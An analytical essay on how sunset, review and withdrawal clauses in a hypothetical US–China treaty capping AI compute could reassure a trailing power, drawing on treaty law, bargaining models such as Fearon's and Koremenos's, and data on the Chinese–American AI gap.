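# Sunset, review and withdrawal clauses as reassurance for temporarily inferior treaty parties

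## What are sunset, review and withdrawal clauses, and why would a trailing AI power care about them?

Many treaties limit things like the number of warships or nuclear warheads a state may own, or the amount of greenhouse gas it may emit. Negotiators often base these limits on what each party has when it signs, which can lock in the ranking at that time. The leading state seldom minds, but a state that is behind and expects to catch up (a trailing power) has more reason to hesitate, because the treaty could stop it from catching up. Three common treaty terms can keep that disadvantage from being permanent. A sunset clause ends the treaty, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties extend it. A review clause requires the parties to meet at intervals and examine how the treaty is working. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave lawfully. All three are relevant to proposals to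 limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence, where the United States leads and China trails.

Under a treaty that freezes the ranking of powers, a rising state falls further behind where it would otherwise have been each year. If a trailing power owns 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and expects to gain two percentage points a year, a treaty that holds it at 10 percent leaves it two points short after one year and ten points short after five. The year-end shortfalls add up to 30 points over five years and 110 over ten, so doubling the life of the treaty nearly quadruples the total. These figures are invented, and real states misjudge their prospects. The totals also omit losses that continue after the treaty ends, since a state leaving the five-year treaty still has 10 percent instead of the 20 it would have reached.

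### Who has to act

The clauses differ in who must do something, and in what happens if nobody does.

| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | All parties | Agree to extend | The treaty or limit ends on the set date |
| Withdrawal | Any one party | Give notice, sometimes with reasons | The treaty continues |
| Review | Usually all parties | Agree on a change | The parties meet and the terms stay as they were |

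The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, sorts treaty terms in a similar way, with withdrawal as a unilateral tool and limited duration and amendment as collective ones. The distinction is less sharp in a bilateral treaty. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, notes that one party's withdrawal ends such a treaty for both. Either party can also let a treaty with a sunset clause expire by refusing to extend it.

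Sunset and withdrawal clauses both give a trailing power a way out that the other side cannot block. Under a sunset clause, the trailing power only has to wait for the treaty to expire, and a state that wants to keep the treaty has to persuade the other side to extend it. To use a withdrawal clause, the trailing power must announce that it is leaving and wait out a notice period, most often six or twelve months. Some treaties add an extraordinary-events clause, which requires the leaving state to say which events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A review clause gives no way out, because a leading power that likes the terms can attend every meeting and refuse to change them.

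Real treaties combine these clauses. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year limit, an option to extend by five years, and a right to withdraw on six months' notice because of extraordinary events. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes it along with seven other treaty regimes, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty bound its parties for about 14 years and then stayed in force until one of them gave two years' notice, so the 14-year date was not a sunset.

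The terms of a withdrawal clause can undo the reassurance it offers. Some clauses allow exit at any time, others only after a fixed number of years, at fixed intervals or after a named event. A right to leave that begins in year ten is worth less to a fast-rising state than a sunset in year five. Helfer compares exit rights to insurance against a bargain that turns out badly, but they also make the other side's promise slightly less reliable.

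### When the treaty says nothing

A treaty can also omit any terms on how it ends. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, reprinted by the British foreign ministry in FCDO (1980), supplies fallback rules for such cases.

Article 54 sets the ordinary rule that a treaty may end, or a party may leave, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. A trailing power without a written exit right would therefore need the leading power's consent.

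Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on termination or withdrawal. A state cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties can be shown to have intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers have argued about the second exception since the drafting. Helfer traces the wording to a compromise in the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the Convention. One of its rapporteurs, Gerald Fitzmaurice, presumed that treaties without exit provisions bind indefinitely, but made exceptions for alliances and commercial agreements. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, rejected the general presumption and instead listed treaties by type, with disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. His lists were left out of the final text, but a limit on computing power looks more like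 disarmament than trade, so a state that wanted to hold China to a treaty with no exit provision could cite Waldock.

In 1971 Senegal denounced two conventions on the law of the sea that had no exit clause, arguing that they profited "the wealthier, the better equipped". A trailing AI power might one day want to make a similar argument. The United Kingdom replied that the conventions did not permit unilateral exit and that it could not accept the denunciation as valid.

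Article 62 allows withdrawal for changed circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state that signs while expecting to catch up has foreseen the change, so it does not qualify. It probably fails the last condition too, since its obligations under a fixed ceiling stay the same however much its prospects improve. Finke suggests a likelier case for AI, in which a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But once negotiators have discussed that possibility, they can hardly call it unforeseen.

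Under Article 70, terminating a treaty frees the parties from further performance but does not undo the legal situations the treaty has already created. Termination gives no party a right to have dismantled equipment restored, so parties that want something returned or rebuilt need to write a reversion rule into the treaty.

China acceded to the Convention in 1997, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. Helfer considers it an open question whether the exit rules bind non-parties as customary law. A trailing power would therefore be unwise to rely on these rules to leave a treaty when it could ask for an exit clause.

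### What a compute cap limits

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and a cap on it can apply to either of two quantities.

A cap on installed chips limits the stock of AI chips a state may run. Analysts usually measure this stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The cap affects everything the chips are used for, including training new models, running experiments and answering customers' questions.

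Finke assumes a cap on single training runs, which limits the total number of calculations used to train one model. It doesn't limit how many chips a country owns or how many models it trains. Developers can still make progress by improving their training data and algorithms, so a trailing power whose strength lies in its researchers could keep rising under such a cap.

Under a hypothetical ceiling of 10^26 operations per model, two developers could lawfully train models of the same size at very different speeds. An H100 that does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, some 40 percent of its rated speed, would need 2.9 million days to reach the ceiling. A developer with 100,000 of these chips would reach it in 29 days, and one with 10,000 would take 290. The first developer could therefore train ten such models in the time the second takes to train one.

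No treaty between the United States and China caps either quantity. Finke describes efforts toward an international agreement as still at a very early stage, and the draft texts come from researchers rather than from the two governments. Both governments have voiced concern about the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), but that is far short of agreeing on a numerical cap. The existing limits are one-sided. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of such computing power in overseas data centres. China never signed these limits and cannot withdraw from them. Its alternative to a treaty is therefore growth under American controls, which is slower than unrestricted growth and could make a cap seem like a smaller sacrifice.

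### How far behind China is

Researchers usually express the gap in model capability as the number of months since an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, according to the index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends.

The 2026 tests fall inside that range. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, rates the next leading Chinese model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a six-month lag. In cyber capability, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a four-month lag.

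Then Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. In *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. It made that estimate soon after the release, and one set of tests suggests a wider gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the top American models did so on an average of 20. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which ability is tested.

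Reports from the autumn disagree even on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage of a score does not convert into months. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. The next day, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall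 behind*. That is a forecast, and the latest of these test-based figures in months dates from July. Three to nine months is a fair range for the second half of 2026.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US share is even higher, because other US companies also own chips.

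China appears to own about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. Google has around five million, a quarter of the world's stock according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, so the world has about 20 million. China's share is a rough figure because it comes from rounded estimates, and the number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies have been renting abroad. Still, five American companies appear to own about seven times as much AI compute as all of China.

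An end date is useful to a trailing power only if that power believes its position will improve. China can make that case for its AI models, but the case is weaker for its chips, at least while export controls last.

### Unequal numbers and equal ceilings

A treaty can make a state formally inferior by giving it a lower limit than its rival. Freezing installed chips at present holdings would do this to China, because the US limit would be at least seven times the Chinese one. This inequality would be visible to everyone and would end when the limits ended.

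The weaker state can also stay behind when both states have the same limit. Under an equal ceiling on training runs, the richer state can still run more experiments, train more models at the ceiling and serve more customers, if the treaty leaves these unrestricted. At the company level, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The treaty would not create that advantage, so renegotiating the ceiling would not remove it.

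An equal ceiling on installed chips could reverse the positions, leading the stronger power to ask for an early end date. If each state could run ten million H100-equivalents, China could increase its computing capacity fivefold before reaching the limit, while the United States would have to switch off some of its chips.

A sunset therefore does not always favour the trailing power. It does if the treaty gave that power a lower limit than its rival, because the lower limit ends with the treaty. But when an equal ceiling on training runs expires, the leading power is free to use all its chips to train a single model again, and the trailing power loses the one limit that held its rival back.

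## Why might a right to leave make a weaker but rising state more willing to sign?

A rising state can gain from a treaty at first and lose from it later, because the treaty's limits hold it back more each year as its potential grows. If it can leave when the losses begin, it may sign a treaty that it would otherwise refuse. But the leading power then loses the limits on its rival in the later years, which may be when it wanted them most.

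### A worked example

Suppose a cap gives the weaker state a benefit of 3 a year, for instance because both sides take fewer risks with new technology. The state's loss from the cap is 0 in the first year, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and so on. These invented numbers are relative to having no treaty, and a gain in year ten counts as much as a gain in year one.

| Year | Cost of the cap | Benefit minus cost | Running total |
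|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | −4 | −4 |
| 9 | 8 | −5 | −9 |
| 10 | 9 | −6 | −15 |

A ten-year treaty with no right to leave is worth −15 to the trailing power, so it should refuse to sign. A five-year treaty is worth +5. If the trailing power can leave whenever it likes, it will do so after the third or fourth year, with a total of +6 minus whatever it loses by leaving.

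The value of a withdrawal right depends heavily on how much the trailing power would lose by leaving. If it would lose 2 through reputational damage, retaliation and lost cooperation, its total with the withdrawal right is only 4, and it would prefer the five-year sunset, assuming that nobody punishes it for letting a treaty expire. If it would lose 10, it should not sign, even though it would use the right once inside the treaty. Leaving would be better than losing 21 by staying from year five to year ten, but its total would still be −4.

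Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, gives reasons to think that leaving a treaty often harms a state less than breaking it. A state that follows the exit procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules, and it can't face the treaty's own sanctions for leaving. Other states may still punish it in other ways, and quitting an international organisation or a broad package of obligations can hurt its reputation more than breaking one promise would. A notice period makes leaving worse for a state that has not planned ahead. If the trailing power gave a year's notice only after taking a loss under the treaty in year five, it would leave with 3 instead of 5.

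The example also overstates what the trailing power gains from a treaty it can leave, because it assumes that the power returns at once to where it would have been without the treaty. Buying chips and building data centres takes time. If recovery takes a year, the trailing power loses another 5 in year six with no treaty benefit to offset the loss, so a five-year term is worth nothing to it. With free exit, its best option would be to leave after the second or third year with a gain of 3.

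### What the leading power gives up

Suppose the leading power gains one unit of value for each unit of growth the trailing power gives up, and that its other gains and losses from the treaty cancel out.

| Arrangement | Trailing power | Leading power | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no exit | −15 | 45 | 30 |
| Five-year sunset | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Free exit, used after year four | 6 | 6 | 12 |
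| Ten years, no exit, leader pays 2 a year | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Halving the term reduces the leading power's benefit from 45 to 10, because its rival's restraint is worth most in the late years. A short treaty restrains the trailing power mainly while it poses little threat.

The legal scholar Timothy Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) that a rising state could get a better bargain later, when it is stronger, and loses some of that chance by accepting terms that make a treaty hard to leave. Before joining, it will therefore often ask for either a larger share of the benefits or easier exit through a withdrawal clause, a sunset clause or a less binding legal form.

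In the example, the leading power should prefer to offer the larger share. If it gives the trailing power an extra 2 a year for ten years, the trailing power gets the same +5 as under a five-year sunset, and the leading power keeps 25 instead of 10. The treaty produces a joint gain of 3 every year it lasts, so a shorter treaty produces a smaller total gain.

Either side might break such a deal. By year seven the trailing power would have received most of the payments, and from then on it would lose more from the cap than it received, a total loss of 10 by year ten. The leading power could hold back the money until the later years, but then the trailing power would have to trust it to pay. Helfer cites a study of environmental treaties by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach that describes both fears, that the side receiving payment might take the money and leave and that the side paying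 might stop. Restricting exit can ease those fears, so large payments are hard to combine with easy exit. A leading power that has to choose between them may settle for a short treaty even though a long one would produce more.

Meyer also uses the argument to explain why weak agreements often become stricter. One plausible reason is that a state has less need to keep its options open once it has finished rising.

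### When nobody knows who will gain

Meyer's argument starts from a state that expects to grow stronger, while the political scientist Barbara Koremenos starts from uncertainty about the treaty itself. In her formal model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the parties don't know how an agreement will divide the gains, but they learn from experience and can renegotiate. The more uncertain they are, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate.

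A simple example shows how an end date can help both sides. Suppose a treaty produces 10 a year, of which one side will get 9 and the other 1, and neither knows in advance which side it will be. Without a treaty, each would get 3 a year, or 30 over ten years. With the treaty, the lucky side gets 90 over ten years and the unlucky side gets 10, 20 less than if it had stayed out. Now suppose the treaty ends after two years and they agree to split the gains evenly for the other eight. The totals become 58 and 42. The average is still 50, but even the unlucky side now gets more than the 30 it would have had without a treaty.

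The lucky side accepts the new split because the old one has expired, and it would get 5 a year under a new treaty but only 3 without one. If the original treaty had no end date, it could keep its 9.

This is a form of insurance, and its value to a state depends on how much that state dislikes risk. A state that cares only about the average outcome would value both treaties equally. Koremenos (2005) therefore predicts in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states will use finite terms more often when uncertainty and risk aversion are high, and less often when such terms are burdensome. In the case above, if renegotiation reduced each side's payoff by 12, the unlucky side would be back at 30, having gained nothing by signing.

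The parties can also fail to learn from a trial period. They learn less when there is more "noise," Koremenos's word for changes in results that the agreement didn't cause. If Chinese AI developers fell further behind under a compute cap, the reason might be the cap, export controls or a better training method in the United States. The side that was doing well would have an interest in blaming something other than the treaty.

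The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Koremenos (2019) explains in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted flexibility. A limited term with renegotiation settled the dispute. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. Koremenos thinks the fight over shares would have been intractable without the time limit.

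The African producers' growth was already visible in 1962, so the case fits Meyer's argument at least as well as an explanation based on uncertainty. Brazil did not necessarily make a mistake by giving up about a fifth of its share, since it might have lost as much in an open market, and at lower prices.

How hard the clause is to negotiate depends on whether the parties agree about which of them is rising. If they agree, the leading power will want something in return for a time limit. If each expects its own relative position to improve, both may welcome an end date. Forecasts of the gap between Chinese and American AI point in both directions, so Washington and Beijing could each accept a sunset expecting the gap to move in its favor, though at least one of them would be wrong.

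### When the trailing power doubts that it will catch up

A way out is worth less to a state that may never need it. In the worked example, let *p* be the probability that the trailing power's potential grows as the first table assumes. Otherwise, suppose, it stays weak and the cap never costs it anything. The values are then:

- ten years with no exit: 30 − 45*p*
- a five-year term with no renewal: 15 − 10*p*
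- ten years with free exit: 30 − 24*p*

The trailing power should prefer the five-year term to the ten-year lock-in only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Below that, it would do better to keep the treaty's benefits for longer and accept the risk. If the ten-year lock-in were the only offer, it should still sign as long as *p* is below two thirds.

Free exit adds 21*p* to the value of the ten-year treaty, which is 21 for a state that is certain to rise and about 2 for a state with a 10 percent chance. A government that demands an early end date may therefore be fairly confident of catching up, or it may be worried about something else, such as being stuck with a treaty that the other side is violating. It may also be bluffing, since a state that looks confident can ask for more.

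### Shorter terms and easier bargaining

Time limits can also affect how long the parties argue over the terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon models cooperation in two stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Each holds out for the one it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. In the second, they have to enforce the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

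The prize for holding out is the yearly difference between the deals, added up over the life of the agreement. States that care a lot about the future see a large prize and don't mind waiting for it, so they hold out for longer. If neither side gives in immediately, the expected delay in years is

*D* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *D*)]

where *D* is the yearly difference between the two deals, *r* is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each side loses per year without cooperation. In Fearon's own illustration, *D* is 1, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10 percent. The expected delay is then one year, with a 63 percent chance of agreement within the first year. If *r* falls to 5 percent, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of agreement within the first year drops to 39 percent.

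Fearon extends this to cooperation that can last only for a limited time. When states have less time to enjoy a better deal, they gain less by holding out for one, so they settle sooner. By this logic, a trailing power should resist an unequal ratio less if it lasts five years than if it lasts indefinitely. The leading power also has less reason to fight for a five-year ratio.

Fearon's argument may not fully apply to a sunset clause. His time limit is the point at which the gains from cooperation disappear, but a treaty can expire while those gains are still available, and the parties may expect to renew it. If the first set of limits becomes the starting point for the next, China might bargain over a five-year ratio almost as hard as over a permanent one.

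The model also allows only two deals. Fearon notes that in such models, states that can propose any compromise and know each other's interests typically settle at once, however much they care about the future. When states are unsure of those interests, the theory has no single answer. A compute cap could be set at any number, which leaves a lot of room for compromise, but neither government knows how much the other would accept.

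Enforcement works in the opposite direction. The longer states expect to cooperate, the more they lose by cheating, so a long horizon makes more deals enforceable. In Fearon's model, where cheating ends cooperation for good once the other side detects it, a state complies if

*r* × (detection delay in years) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *s*)]

Here *a* is a state's yearly gain from cheating on a partner that complies, *s* is its yearly benefit from the deal, and *c* is its yearly cost once both have stopped cooperating. If *r* = 10 percent, *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, a state that gets 0.5 a year from the deal will comply if it expects the other side to detect cheating within 6.9 years. For a state that gets only 0.2, the limit is 5.1 years. If this state grows strong enough to do well without the treaty, so that *c* falls to 0.2, the limit drops to 2.0 years.

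Only the direction of these numbers is meaningful. An unequal treaty becomes harder to enforce as the disadvantaged state rises, because that state has less to fear from a breakdown. This gives the leading power a reason to accept an end date too, because it might otherwise be left with a treaty that its rival has started to break. An end date also creates an incentive to cheat just before it arrives, which Fearon sets aside.

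### Why the leading power may refuse

The leading power can also foresee having to bargain over renewal with a stronger rival. In the worked example, renewing the original terms for years six to ten would leave the trailing power 20 worse off, so the leading power would have to compensate it by at least that much to keep it in the treaty. Restraint in those years is worth 35 to the leading power, so a deal is still possible, with 15 left to divide. The leading power's total over the ten years is between 10 and 25, depending on how the 15 is divided.

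The leading power should accept a five-year treaty that guarantees it 10 if its only alternative is worth nothing. But suppose it could instead use those five years to turn its lead into a lasting advantage worth 20, and that this chance will be gone by year six. It should then sign only if it can count on at least 10 of the 15 to be divided at renewal. The trailing power might sincerely promise this, since it would still come out ahead. But in year six it will be strong enough to ask for more, and nothing will hold it to the promise. Even if the trailing power handed over its whole gain of 5 from the first term, the leading power would be guaranteed only 15.

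Fearon uses the term "commitment problem" for cases where a state turns down a deal that would benefit it today because the other side will grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. He distinguishes this from ordinary bargaining over shares. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell developed the general argument that bargaining can break down when power is about to shift so far and so quickly that the rising state cannot offer its rival enough now to make up for what the rival will lose later.

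A cap on installed chips might soften this problem while the cap lasts, because it limits the trailing power's actual capacity as well as its legal rights. Most of the danger to the leading power would then come when the treaty ends. Lifting the limits over several years would make the shift in power slower and easier to bargain over.

Fearon doubts that this fear explains many failed negotiations. In studies of trade talks among the United States, Europe and Japan, he finds much hard bargaining for advantage but little evidence that governments feared future military threats or economic extortion. But those talks were among allies, and the fear seems more likely between military rivals.

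A leading power can also refuse to sign because it expects its rival to fall behind. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms despite the cost of the arms race. An American government that expects export controls to widen its lead in AI could make the same argument today, and a sunset clause would do little to persuade it to sign.

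### Exit as a bargaining tool

The right to leave serves as insurance, but Helfer, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that it also gives a state more say while it stays. The notice period gives the other parties several months to offer better terms, and the state can then cancel its departure. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both.

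In year five of the worked example, the trailing power loses 1 by staying, while its restraint is worth 4 to the leading power. The trailing power should therefore be able to get compensation worth between 1 and 4 by threatening to leave. By year ten the range is 6 to 9. The trailing power may never want to leave, and may value the right mostly because threatening to use it will become more effective over time.

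But exit rights usually belong to both sides, and Helfer expects powerful states to benefit much more from them because their departure does more damage. The United States and the European Communities used this power to conclude the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the old trade agreement, which had given developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package of new obligations or lose out.

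A leading AI power could do something similar in the first year of a compute treaty, when the trailing power's own threats are weak. This possibility favors a short treaty that neither side can leave early. In the example, free exit is worth 6 to the trailing power and a five-year term is worth 5, so the fixed term would be better for the trailing power if the leading power used its own exit right to extract more than 1 from it.

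It is less clear how often states leave in order to renegotiate. Huikuri (2024), in *Terminating to Renegotiate*, interviewed policymakers about Ecuador's and Indonesia's decisions to end investment treaties. Ending the treaties led to some new negotiations, but renegotiation was rarely the only motive. Governments left when the political benefits at home made up for the damage to their reputation abroad. The study covers only two countries and one type of treaty, but it suggests that states may use exit less deliberately as a bargaining tool than the theory implies.

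### What easy exit does to the promise

According to Helfer, permissive exit clauses encourage more states to join a treaty and to accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, however, states that fear their partners will quit have less reason to invest in complying with it.

A rising state can ask for too much freedom to leave. Under a compute cap, the leading power might store its surplus chips instead of destroying them, so that it could resume quickly if its rival left. The trailing power would then get less safety from the treaty. If this cut its yearly benefit from 3 to 2, free exit would be worth at most +3, less than the +5 from a firm five-year treaty with the full benefit.

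The number of parties also matters, because a state that leaves a two-party treaty frees its rival from the treaty's limits, while the remaining members of a larger treaty may stay bound. Helfer points out that a state can leave and keep the benefit if the treaty provides something outsiders also enjoy, such as a cleaner environment. A trailing power that could get its 3 a year from outside would have little reason to join or stay.

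*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) shows how free exit can hurt both sides even when the treaty is worth having. In the model, one party is favoured but nobody knows which, and either can quit at any time without penalty. The first reward reveals who is favoured, and the other party then leaves.

Suppose an agreement gives the favoured party an expected 3 a year and the other nothing, while each would get 1 a year without it. Cooperation raises their combined payoff from 2 to 3, but each will sign only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of being favoured. If both believe one party has an 80 percent chance of being favoured, the other expects only 0.6 a year and refuses. If the chances are even, both sign, and a binding agreement would be worth 1.5 a year to each. If either can leave freely, the agreement is worth only about 1.08 a year to each, assuming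 a 10 percent discount rate and a reward every two years on average, because it ends when the first reward arrives.

Koremenos argues that learning who gains makes a better bargain possible, but the parties in this model can't renegotiate, so the loser can only stay or quit. Bowen and colleagues find that, under some conditions, slower learning makes the parties and the wider public better off because the agreement lasts longer. If the United States and China doubted that they could renegotiate a cap, they would have reason to be careful about giving each other a quick exit.

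The result also depends on where the benefit of 3 a year comes from. The example assumes that it comes from greater safety, at no loss to the leading power. If the leading power instead gives up 3 a year to provide it, perhaps by letting its rival buy technology that it would otherwise withhold, the leading power loses 3, 2 and 1 in the first three years, breaks even in the fourth and gains from the fifth. With free exit, the trailing power leaves just before the fifth year, and the leading power loses 6 in total. With a five-year term, it loses 5. With a ten-year lock-in, it gains 15, but the trailing power loses 15. Each side's gain is the other's loss, so no end date or exit right would produce a treaty that both should sign.

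## Do treaty records show that states use time limits and exit rights this way?

States write end dates and exit rights into many treaties, and end dates are more common where future gains are hard to predict. That fits the theory that time limits serve as insurance. There is much less evidence about trailing powers, because few researchers have recorded which party was behind and expected to catch up.

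### End dates and uncertainty

In 2005 Koremenos tested her model on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. The results strongly supported the model, including its prediction that states use end dates more often when uncertainty is high.

The sample in Koremenos's 2019 essay contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, more than two thirds of them from 1970 to 1999. More than half have an end date, and 60 percent involve high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperating. According to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, over 80 percent of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

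Uncertainty is hard to measure. According to Koremenos's 2009 working paper, one group of coders judged the problems each agreement had to solve, and another recorded its terms by answering more than 500 questions about design. This kept coders from calling a situation uncertain just because the treaty had an end date. But someone coding a coffee agreement decades later could know how far the market had moved, which the negotiators could not have known.

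The definition of high uncertainty is also broad. An agreement qualifies if changes or shocks could substantially alter who gains from it over time, or if there is great doubt about how it will work in practice. This covers a treaty between two states that cannot predict which of them will benefit, but it may also cover one between a leading power and a rival that everyone expects to rise. The result therefore supports Koremenos's argument about insurance without ruling out Meyer's argument about rising states.

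*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) cites research by Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam showing that earlier cooperation between the parties also influences treaty design. Two pairs of states facing the same uncertainty could therefore write different terms on duration or exit. The United States and China have a different history from two allies, so an average across all treaties may be a poor guide to the terms they would accept in a compute treaty.

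### When an ended treaty counts as a failure

Some studies measure commitment by how long agreements last. Julian Nyarko did this for agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, and found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. He took this as a sign that treaties are the more serious promise.

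Koremenos objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that include the United States, the executive agreements are far more likely than the others to have end dates and to involve high uncertainty. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with surplus farm goods. Cotton was important in all four, while tobacco and tallow dropped out of some of the later ones. A survival study would count these as several short-lived agreements, even though the cooperation continued and the parties could adjust it every few years.

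A permanent treaty may also require very little of its members. Koremenos writes that the coffee agreements, which all had end dates, arguably required a bigger change in behaviour than the permanent convention against racial discrimination, which is still in force. Comparing treaties by lifespan would favour the convention regardless of what it achieved.

Research on arms control has a similar problem. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, gives the Washington Naval Treaty a success score of 0.4, against 1 for the agreements on Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, which are still in effect. His notes attribute the low score to the treaty ending after 13 years and to Italy later going to war with France and Britain. That war began in 1940, four years after the treaty's limits ended, so it is weak evidence about whether the limits worked while they were in force.

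Lippert also describes the treaty as one that would expire unless renewed, but it ended by withdrawal after Japan gave notice in 1934. Anyone using his data to compare sunset clauses with exit rights would have to correct this first. Across 22 cases, his article tests four possible influences on success: great power rivalry, limits on national forces, demilitarisation and delegation to an outside body. It does not test treaty length.

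A larger arms control dataset doesn't settle the matter either. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the database of Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted the agreements by oversight:

- independent verification
- reporting by the parties themselves, which nobody verifies
- consultation
- no oversight at all

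Nearly 40 percent fall in the last group. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

These counts cover how treaties were designed and when states made them, but not how often they failed. Wan and colleagues call the decline in verified agreements the "Great Expiry", but they include both New START, which reached its end date in February 2026, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended after the United States withdrew in 2019. They suggest that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. This is plausible, but their analysis came out of a two-day research event and does not test it against other explanations. A trailing power can't use the analysis to judge whether a sunset makes an arms treaty more or less likely to succeed.

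### Notice periods and membership

The average agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book. The time a state must wait before leaving varies more. Peacock and colleagues report that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, and found longer notice periods where states had stronger incentives to cheat.

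Peacock and colleagues then asked whether notice periods affect who joins. They collected 619 environmental agreements with at least three parties and modelled which states signed them between 2004 and 2014. Their model compares each type of clause with a notice period of exactly twelve months.

| Notice period | Share of agreements | Odds of a state signing, relative to twelve months |
|---|---|---|
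| Over twelve months | About 2% | 10.7 times |
| Exactly twelve months | About 34% | 1 |
| Under twelve months | Just over a quarter | 0.16 times |
| None stated | About 36% | 0.57 times |

If a state had a 5 percent chance of signing an agreement with twelve months' notice, the odds in the table would imply a 36 percent chance with longer notice and less than 1 percent with shorter notice. States seem to want the right to leave, but not a right that lets their partners leave quickly. That would favour a long notice period for a compute cap, even though a short one gives a trailing power more freedom.

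The finding about long notice is fragile, however. It rests on about a dozen agreements, and in data from 1994 to 2004, long notice is associated with fewer signatures rather than more. Negotiators also choose notice periods to suit the problem, so agreements with long notice probably differ from the rest in ways the model doesn't control for.

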